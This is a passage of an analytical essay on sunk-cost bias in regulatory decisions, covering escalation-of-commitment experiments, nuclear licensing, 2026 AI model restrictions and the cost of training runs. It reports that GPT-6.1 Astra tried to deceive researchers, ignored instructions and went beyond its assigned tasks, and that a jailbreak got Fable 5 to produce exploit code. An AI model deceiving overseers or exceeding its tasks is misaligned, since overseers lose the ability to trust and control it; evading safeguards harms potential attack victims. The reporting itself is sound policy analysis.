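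These rulings protect a regulator's alternatives better than they limit sunk costs. Judges can easily see that a timber sale rules out alternatives, because a felled forest cannot be put back. But the owner of a half-built plant can always abandon it, so a developer could spend most of its budget during a review without ruling out any alternative. That spending would still raise the threshold for refusal. To prevent this, a law would have to limit spending during the review.

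## Experiments on past spending, one's own and other people's

In his Tellico dissent, Justice Powell treated $53 million as money that the ruling would waste, although none of it was his. The officials who licensed Shoreham and Seabrook had not paid for those reactors either. The sunk-cost effect can distort their decisions only if it affects people who did not spend the money themselves. Psychologists once had reason to doubt that it does, because they explained the effect as a way of defending one's own choices. Later experiments also found it in people who had not done the spending, but mostly with imaginary money, and none of the studies below tested regulators.

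### Defending one's own choice

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a financial executive. Half chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Everyone then read how the chosen division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. Students who had picked a division that did well, and all those whose predecessor had chosen, gave the chosen division about $9 million on average.

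Staw's students had no money of their own at stake, so they were defending their earlier decision. An agency that granted a construction permit is in a similar position. A newly appointed official should feel little pressure to defend the permit, since failure had little effect on the later decisions of students who had inherited the original choice.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people, who simply invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment and Regret Aversion* (2025), found partial support. The idea that people escalate to justify themselves, which Ross and Staw later applied to Shoreham, therefore has weaker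 experimental support than its fame suggests.

### The nearly finished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students in Ohio and Oregon about a company developing a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling one that was faster and far more economical. Some students imagined they ran the company, and others read about a firm called Acme. In some versions the plane was nearly finished, while in others an employee had only suggested it.

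| Project | Already spent | Still to spend | Students in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yours, 90% complete | About $9 million | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Yours, new proposal | Nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Yours, larger new proposal | Nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme's, 90% complete | About $9 million | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme's, new proposal | Nothing | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

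The Acme students were somewhat like regulators, because they were judging a project that other people had started and paid for. Past spending still seemed to influence them a great deal. The gap in support between the finished and the proposed plane was 58 percentage points among them, compared with 69 among students who imagined running the company themselves.

But these gaps probably overstate the sunk-cost effect. In the first version, $1 million completes a plane that costs $10 million to develop. In the second, it pays for a whole plane, which is probably worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and raised the new proposal to $10 million, but then the company had to spend ten times as much as in the first version. A student who ignored past spending could prefer the nearly finished plane to either proposal, just as a regulator can reasonably approve a finished plant but reject the same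 plant when it is only a proposal. A fairer test would have offered some students a 90% complete plane that had cost the company nothing.

The question also emphasised that the plane was almost done, much as the Tellico poll described the dam as 95% complete. Later experimenters varied the money spent and the closeness to completion separately, and some found that closeness mattered more. A plant waiting for its operating licence is both expensive and nearly complete, so an official could feel pressure to approve it that comes mainly from its being nearly complete and has little to do with the money spent.

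Past spending may also affect how people read evidence. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, students given the nearly finished project said 41% on average, and those given the new proposal said 34%. Some of that difference could again be reasonable, because the planes were not the same. But if spending does raise such estimates, a safety-only law offers less protection than it seems to. Justice Douglas feared that officials would want to save the money invested in the Fermi reactor, but an official without that motive might still judge an expensive plant to be safer than it is.

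Knowing about the sunk-cost fallacy did not seem to help people avoid it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Twenty of 61 economics students, who had all studied sunk costs that semester, chose the expensive trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Teaching an agency's staff about sunk costs probably wouldn't solve the problem.

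Arkes and Blumer quote a 1981 magazine article in which a nuclear executive hoped to take advantage of sunk-cost thinking. He wanted the industry to start building more plants before its opponents noticed. He predicted that by the time they challenged the licence, "no one in their right mind will stop us", which could be true even if every regulator were rational.

### When somebody else has paid

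*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) directly tested whether other people's past spending affects our decisions, in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, participants imagined being full after a few bites of a very rich cake. Either they or a friend had bought it, for $15 at a local bakery or for $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. Participants were more likely to say they would finish the expensive cake, whoever had bought it.

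In another experiment, people chose between flights to Cancun and Montreal that someone had accidentally booked for the same weekend. They were more likely to choose the trip they wanted less when it had cost more, even when friends had paid for it. Olivola found a similar pattern in a question about whether to continue an airline company's research project.

In a further version, the buyer was a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger, and closeness made no clear difference. Nor did it matter whether the buyer would see what happened to the cake. These results suggest that the finding isn't explained by politeness, such as a worry that leaving a friend's expensive cake might seem ungrateful. They also make the finding more relevant to regulators, because a developer is usually a stranger to the official who rules on its plant.

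More recent work points to social expectations. De Mattei and Michael ran four experiments with 1,481 people and found that another person's effort could increase persistence even more than one's own, even when the effort could be put towards a new goal instead of being wasted. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* used a real task instead of imagined choices. People persisted more after a partner had put in effort, and also when they believed the partner could see their decision. Olivola, however, had found no such effect of being watched.

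If these results carry over to regulators, a new official is less protected from sunk-cost pressure than Staw's experiment implied. Someone who never signed the construction permit may still feel that refusing a licence would let down the people who built the plant. An official who did sign it could feel this and also want to defend the permit.

### Smaller effects with real money

*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* separates decisions about whether to continue a project from decisions about whether to use something already paid for. The nearly finished aircraft and a half-built reactor are examples of the first kind. A finished reactor waiting for its operating licence is closer to the second kind, like a theatre ticket on the night of the play.

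Arkes and Blumer ran the best-known experiment on past spending at their university's theatre. They randomly gave the first 60 season-ticket buyers the normal price of $15, a $2 discount or a $7 discount. They then excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the $2 discount group and 3.29 for the $7 discount group. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

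In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) object that a discount might have made buyers think the plays were worse. They also list field experiments on water purification, mosquito nets and extra tutorials, none of which found that paying more for something made people use it more.

Their own online experiment avoided the problem. They told 1,806 people in advance that entry to a paid counting task would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, and then set the price at random. Paying $2 more kept people at the task only 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes. This small effect (0.09 standard deviations) narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis.

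A second experiment, covering 11,328 YouTube videos, varied how long viewers had to wait before they could skip an advertisement. Viewers who had to wait longer did not watch more of the video overall, and more of them left before it started.

These costs were tiny, and wasting two dollars would not have drawn press coverage. Billions might affect an official more, or differently. Still, the most careful tests with real costs found a much smaller effect than the questionnaires did, so the 85% in favour of the aircraft is not a reliable guide to how regulators behave.

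The broader literature supports the effect more strongly. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more after spending more money or time. Some experiments have also found a weaker effect for time than for money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated them with 821 Americans in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023) and again found a difference between the two in the first experiment. An agency mostly invests years of staff work in a plant, so its own sunk costs may influence it less than the developer's would.

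### Replacing the person who decides

If people keep funding a failing project to defend their earlier choices, someone else should decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, with 123 employees who had managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The employees read that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale, had spent $60,000 of it and would probably lose to a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. On those figures, continuing would lose another $20,000 on average.

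Half of the employees imagined that they had approved the original spending, and half imagined that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied whether the feedback praised or criticised that decision.

| Who approved the spending | Feedback | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 10 | 21 |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 20 | 9 |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 17 | 11 |
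| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 | 15 |

Overall, responsibility made little difference. Half of those who had approved the spending continued, as did 45% of those who had inherited it. Replacing the decision maker helped only in comparison with people who had received praise. People who had approved the spending and then heard that it was a mistake were the most willing to stop.

This contradicts other advice from Staw and Ross, who thought managers would find it easier to stop if the firm reassured them that the first decision had been sensible. The finding suggests that open criticism of a construction permit might help the agency that granted it. But the criticism here was private and imaginary, and the employees were not defending a decision before a congressional committee.

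Replacing the decision-maker also works less well when the newcomer feels close to the person who left. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 undergraduates a version of Staw's problem in which another student had made the first, failing investment. Participants told to imagine that student's thoughts and feelings invested more in the division he had chosen than those told to stay objective. A second experiment, with 54 undergraduates, found the same effect when a manager had hired someone who then performed badly.

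In a third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about working either with other people or alone before they took over the investment. Those who wrote about working together gave more to the failing division and felt worse about themselves after learning how it had done. All three samples were small, and two of the results only just reached significance, so the experiments need repeating with more people.

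Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a simpler explanation. They found that people responsible for a choice persisted because they liked the option more, and that responsibility had no further effect. Newcomers who already preferred the same option reinvested about as much as the people who had chosen it. A new commissioner who has spent a career promoting nuclear power may therefore be no more willing to refuse a reactor than the one who approved its construction. At Kalkar, too, the minister's opinion of nuclear power may have mattered more than the fact that he had no earlier permits to defend.

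### Targets, accountability and monitoring

An agency that can't replace its officials can change the conditions under which they decide. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several such changes in an experiment with students. The students invested less in a losing course of action if they had set minimum targets beforehand and would change course if they missed them. They also invested less if they expected others to judge how they had reached the decision rather than its outcome.

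Accountability, the second remedy, has not replicated well. In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the original materials as closely as they could and did not find the effects of accountability. They then ran another experiment with stronger accountability, and the replication archive FORRT records the whole attempt as a failed replication. Accountability can even backfire. In a 1979 simulation by Fox and Staw, people committed most to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

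The replication tested accountability, so it doesn't affect the finding on targets, though that finding rests on one experiment with students. The acceptance criteria in an American combined licence work much like those targets, because officials set the required test results before construction. Such criteria should help both the official who approved the project and a successor, since neither has to decide late in the project what counts as failure.

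*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined escalation among professionals, using real commercial lending decisions at banks. Monitoring lenders more closely reduced escalation, and so did handing a loan to someone else. But some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating. If a downgrade brings scrutiny or means losing the account, a lender has a reason to avoid it.

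Like a regulator, a loan officer has approved something that later needs an honest reassessment, although the money at stake is the bank's own. Wherever bad news sets off a review, the person who gave the approval could be tempted to hide it. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff once proposed that a failed review during construction should automatically lead to suspension. Under that rule, an official who had granted the permit and feared a suspension would have been tempted to pass a doubtful part. A new official would have less to hide in old records, but would soon have their own judgements to protect. Reviews on fixed dates, by people who did not issue the permit, would reduce this temptation because nobody would have to report a fault to start one.

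### A reputation for keeping commitments

Some researchers think it can be reasonable to continue a project because of past spending, since other people reward it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, asked American adults to judge a chief executive who was 90% of the way through developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated the executive as more honest and benevolent if he finished the product than if he stopped.

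In a second experiment, 602 people could send real money to someone who had supposedly faced the same choice. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the recipient could return some of it. People sent 60% of their money to those who had chosen to finish and 47% to those who had stopped. In a third experiment, people who chose to finish returned 35% of the money and the others returned 31%, so the trust was partly deserved.

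Umphres (2020) found something similar in experiments with 2,754 American adults: observers thought people who continued after an investment were more competent and warmer. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. Mattei (2025), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, reports that voters also reward decision makers who stay committed. An elected politician who supports a half-built dam may therefore be judging voters' preferences correctly.

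A better reputation is a future benefit, so counting it in the forward-looking comparison is not a sunk-cost fallacy. But the public gains nothing if approving a dangerous plant only makes an official more popular. It may gain a good deal if companies trust an agency to keep its word, because they can then plan and borrow more cheaply.

Whether a refusal would damage that trust depends on what the agency promised. Refusing the Fermi reactor a licence would have broken no promise, and an agency that has promised to refuse unsafe plants protects its reputation by refusing them. In the trust experiments, the executive's only visible commitment was to finish the product, so the results don't show how people would judge an official who had promised in advance to stop.

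## Trained AI models held back from release in 2026

In 2026 companies and the US government held back several trained AI models, so there is now some evidence from decisions about real products. The AI company Anthropic limited one model to selected partners. The government then issued an order that took two of Anthropic's later models offline, and it asked OpenAI to limit another model. In September OpenAI decided not to release a model it had planned to launch.

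| Model | Who decided | What happened | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Restricted access | From April |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, by binding order | Suspension, then return with changes | 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Restricted access, then wide release | 26 June to 9 July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Refusal | From 28 September |

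Only the last decision, which the developer made, looks permanent. The government's two interventions each ended within three weeks, and neither was based on a law that requires approval before a model's release. These cases therefore can't show whether a regulator with the power to withhold approval would permanently refuse a finished model.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos for selected partners

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. It withheld the model from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The Information reported that Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners instead.

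Other developers also restricted access. OpenAI vetted everyone who applied to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, including government departments, and Google offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to approved defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that the best model a business can buy is now deliberately a step behind the best the developers have.

An AI developer can release a finished model only to selected partners. A reactor's owner has no equivalent option, because a running plant puts all its neighbours at risk. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone would bring 6 billion dollars in benefits and 7 billion in expected harm, while releasing it only to a group of careful partners would bring 2 billion in benefits and half a billion in expected harm. General release would lose 1 billion, refusal would gain nothing, and limited release would gain 1.5 billion. A regulator who can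 choose limited release has less reason to approve general release of a dangerous model just to avoid wasting it.

Anthropic's restriction on this kind of model lasted about two months. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners doing defensive work. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* (2026) describes the other, Claude Fable 5, as a public version of a Mythos-class model. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. Like the extra safety equipment in the earlier plant example, the safeguards let the company sell something it had thought too dangerous to sell without them.

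### An order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic, effective immediately, to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It set out its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

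The government used its power over exports, which lets it control foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no comparable earlier use of that power by the United States. This case came closest of any in 2026 to a binding refusal, but export law did not require Anthropic to get approval before selling a model to Americans.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*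 (2026), the technique did not expose those abilities, and eight older or weaker models could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the eight models, several of them made by competitors, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the comparison. That comparison covers only what the researchers extracted, and officials may have worried about what a more determined attacker could get the same way.

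Suspending a model already in use harms customers more than blocking its launch, because they have begun to rely on it. Having to switch back is a new loss for them, so regulators need a stronger reason to suspend a model than to block its launch. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government still suspended the model, even though it was finished and popular.

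The order was easier to defend because officials could quickly reverse it. Anthropic kept the trained model and could switch it back on within a day, whereas nobody could have restored the Tellico valley after TVA flooded it. Officials also blamed the company's "recklessness", which protected them from blame for the disruption. Declaring a model permanently unfit for use would be harder to defend.

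The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing.

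It is unclear which of these changes mattered most. Anthropic reported that government testers had judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier was a modest improvement, and the promises may have done more to end the dispute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* linked the decision to those promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Fortune (2026), spoke more vaguely of ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

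### GPT-5.6 and the White House's request

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The US government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had not planned any restriction, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

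The request was not legally binding. On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes a framework that would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies had not finished the framework when GPT-5.6 was ready, so OpenAI and the officials had to improvise.

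The order provides only that its section on new models does not authorise a licensing requirement, although a White House official later said the order barred mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so the government could impose export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

OpenAI had just seen this happen to its main competitor, so it may not have felt free to refuse. But Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Both could be true if OpenAI was willing to cooperate but not to limit its customers.

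OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

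OpenAI had already tested whether its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, could attack the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions.

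According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that office had a budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought it needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it. An underfunded office probably has to rely heavily on the developer's own tests, much as American nuclear inspectors relied on the builders' quality assurance.

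OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access. Altman had hoped for a gap of a couple of weeks, so the government did not hold the model much longer than he expected. The known changes are small. In the preview, a larger model reviewed risky conversations after a classifier had flagged them. By the wide release, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI described a monitor that no longer relied only on those flags. The company may have improved the monitoring during the preview, but there is no sign that the government demanded it.

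Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. The White House denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Axios had earlier reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Other critics complained that the government had no published criteria and no appeal process.

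This makes the case hard to use as evidence about sunk costs. At Byron, outsiders could see that nobody had lowered the pass marks to save the plant, but nobody can check this for GPT-5.6. The 13-day review could have been thorough and found the model safe, or reviewers could have hurried it to get the model onto the market.

Even a short delay can be expensive for an AI model, because a better one soon replaces it. A two-week delay hardly matters for a reactor that can run for decades. But restricted access took up at least a seventh of the time between GPT-5.6 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. A six-month review could leave a model obsolete. Officials could then stop a model without refusing approval, as North Rhine-Westphalia did with the reactor at Kalkar, but much faster.

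### What the companies objected to

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned its training costs in these public statements. OpenAI complained that government control of access kept the best tools from businesses, software developers and people defending computer systems. Anthropic pointed to its existing users and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading companies. Both arguments concern future losses, so they belong in a forward-looking comparison.

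Nobody in the government publicly defended a release on the grounds that the company had already spent so much, which was how Lewis Strauss had defended the Fermi reactor's subsidy.

But the companies had little reason to claim financial hardship. OpenAI expected to sell GPT-5.6 within weeks, and Anthropic called the order on Fable 5 a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up. A developer facing a permanent ban would have much more to lose and might argue differently. Most of the discussions were also private.

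The influence of expected revenue is easier to see than that of money already spent. According to Axios, American developers were competing with one another and with increasingly capable Chinese companies, so every week of delay could lose them customers. The executive order also made it American policy to promote the AI industry and criticised "overly burdensome regulation". Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the officials who reviewed these models worked for a government that wanted the industry to succeed. They might have hurried the releases for that reason even if training had cost nothing.

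Anthropic did not object to late refusal in principle. In its statement protesting against the order, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. This position is notable because the company had just lost access to its own customers, although it is easier to support such a power in general than to accept its use.

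### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October.

GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system does what its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That makes these faults especially dangerous, because people would be watching it less closely.

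"Didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a narrow miss, while the Journal's description sounds worse. Without the test scores and the required standard, outsiders can't tell which is more accurate. According to OpenAI's account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, it had recently paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. If the stricter thresholds applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had set them before it had to decide on the October launch, and they would have worked like the minimum targets in Simonson and Staw's experiment.

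OpenAI decided not to release the model, even though it had paid for the training, chosen the project and planned the launch. Research on escalation of commitment would lead us to expect a release, because OpenAI had its own decisions to defend as well as its own money at stake.

The cost of training GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to be public, but OpenAI may have lost fairly little by shelving it. The model would have launched within about two months of GPT-6 Astra, and a model released so soon after another may reuse much of its predecessor's training. OpenAI could also study what went wrong and perhaps keep training the same model, in which case part of the training cost would not be sunk.

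GPT-6 Astra also remained on sale. Suppose a new model would earn 6 billion dollars, but customers would spend 5 billion of that on the older model if the new one were never released. Holding back the new model would then cost the company only 1 billion. The company should hold it back if the expected damage from release to its reputation, its customers and everyone else it cares about exceeds 1 billion, even though it has already paid for the training. Shoreham's owner had no older reactor to use instead, so the same decision would have cost it far more.

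On 17 November, only seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, calls GPT-6 Astra its predecessor. On a test of professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it was also 20% cheaper per token, the small unit of text by which OpenAI charges.

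It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of GPT-6.1 Astra or came from a separate training run. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle this, because a company would naturally compare a new product with the last one it sold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the new models, has a section on deception, so the shelved model's faults did receive attention. If OpenAI corrected the old model, September's decision was a delay for repairs, like Byron's, but if it trained a new one, it abandoned a finished product.

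The refusal covered only the October launch of one model. OpenAI had also been selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model with the same version number, until GPT-6.2 Sol replaced it. A company that decides not to release a model may still use it internally, where a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions could do harm. A regulator who refused a model for these reasons would have to decide whether the refusal also applied to the developer's own staff. Nuclear regulators don't face this question, because a reactor can't run at all without an operating licence.

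The case shows that a developer can hold back its own finished model when it has an older one to sell and a replacement on the way. It is weaker evidence of what a developer with one product and large debts would do, or a regulator that has to overrule a company that wants to launch.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, could produce such a conflict. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to obey the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the European market or recall it.

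The Commission can first evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also hold talks with the developer before imposing any measures, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding. Anthropic's negotiations over Fable 5 followed a similar course without any such procedure. A developer that ignores the Commission's demands can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of 40 billion euros, the limit would be 1.2 billion euros.

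Article 93 allows these measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". That gives officials more discretion than the American nuclear law, under which only safety counted. European authorities must generally act proportionately, so the Commission could consider what European users would lose if a model became unavailable. It could legitimately treat a finished, useful model more leniently than a planned one. But an official who was reluctant to waste the developer's investment could use the same words to conceal that reluctance.

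Developers do not need the Commission's approval under the act to train or release a model, so a model stays on sale if the Commission does nothing. At Kalkar, by contrast, state officials could stop the reactor by never deciding. A European official who found it hard to act against an expensive model could put off the decision, leaving no approval or refusal on record.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used this power to take a model off the market. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to investigate a complicated product, so its inaction is weak evidence about whether it would be willing to use the power.

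## Should permission come before an AI training run?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all decided whether to hold back models that the developers had already paid to train. A government could instead require permission before the training run. Justice Douglas's dissent in the Fermi case suggests one reason to do so. Applied to AI, his argument is that officials will be reluctant to refuse a model that cost a billion dollars to train. The strength of this argument depends on how much of that money a refusal would actually waste and how often officials would give in to the pressure to approve.

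### What a training run costs

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train, according to the research group Epoch AI. The estimate assumes 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $2 an hour.

Estimates of how fast training costs are rising differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database, the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 had in 2023. Costs therefore roughly doubled each year, while growth of 3.5 times a year would have multiplied them by more than sixty. The database covers only some models, so it may be missing the most expensive recent runs. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which still looks reasonable.

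A billion dollars matters less to a leading AI developer than Shoreham's $5.6 billion did to a local electricity company. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a billion-dollar run would take 2% of that amount. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, but companies this large could not easily claim that one refusal would bankrupt them.

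Even within research, final runs account for only a small part of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. The margins of error are wide and three companies are a small sample, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three, despite their great differences in size.

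Many of these experiments come before the final run. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said that developers want to be sure of their methods first, so that the large spending will "actually pay off". If OpenAI's 2024 ratio applied to a single model with a billion-dollar final run, the company would have spent about $9 billion on other research before asking for permission to train. A company applying for a reactor's construction permit, by contrast, has usually paid for little more than a design and an application. Permission to train would therefore come before the biggest single computation, but after much of the research spending.

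### What the developer keeps

Most of that research isn't wasted if officials refuse one model, because the developer can use the training data and the methods that worked in experiments for the next one. Epoch AI makes this point about GPT-5, whose research probably helped with later models such as GPT-6. The 9 billion is therefore a poor measure of what a refusal would cost, whether it came before or after the final run.

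The developer also keeps its chips, but it loses the months it used them to train the refused model. It could have rented them out during that time, as SpaceX does with some of its data centres. In a 2024 study of GPT-4 and other leading models of that period, Epoch AI attributed 47% to 67% of development costs to hardware, 29% to 49% to research staff, and 2% to 6% to energy. The developer can move both the staff and the chips to another project afterwards.

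Even the trained model may be partly reusable. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, and then adapt it with further training, called post-training. Denain and Wu think the models these companies sold privately to particular customers probably needed only a little extra training on top of a base the companies had already built. If the danger comes from the last stage of training, the developer can go back to the base and try again, but most of the run is lost if the base itself is dangerous.

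### The cost of a month's delay

OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after only four months, and Epoch AI estimates that the model's gross profit in that time did not cover what OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before launch. A model like that can still be a good investment, since it attracts customers and investors for the next one.

Suppose a model would bring 3 billion dollars in benefits, spread evenly over the four months before its replacement arrives. If a review after training delays the model's release but not its replacement, each month of review loses 750 million dollars of those benefits. A two-month review would lose 1.5 billion, more than the training run cost. Even officials who ignore sunk costs will therefore have a good reason to hurry a review after training, although a hurried review is more likely to miss something.

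A month's review before training also postpones the launch, but it probably costs the developer less than a month's review afterward, when the finished model gets older while it waits. During a review before training, the developer can use its chips for other work and improve the design with newer methods. If it applies while it is still running experiments, the review may cause no delay at all.

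### When late review is worth the risk

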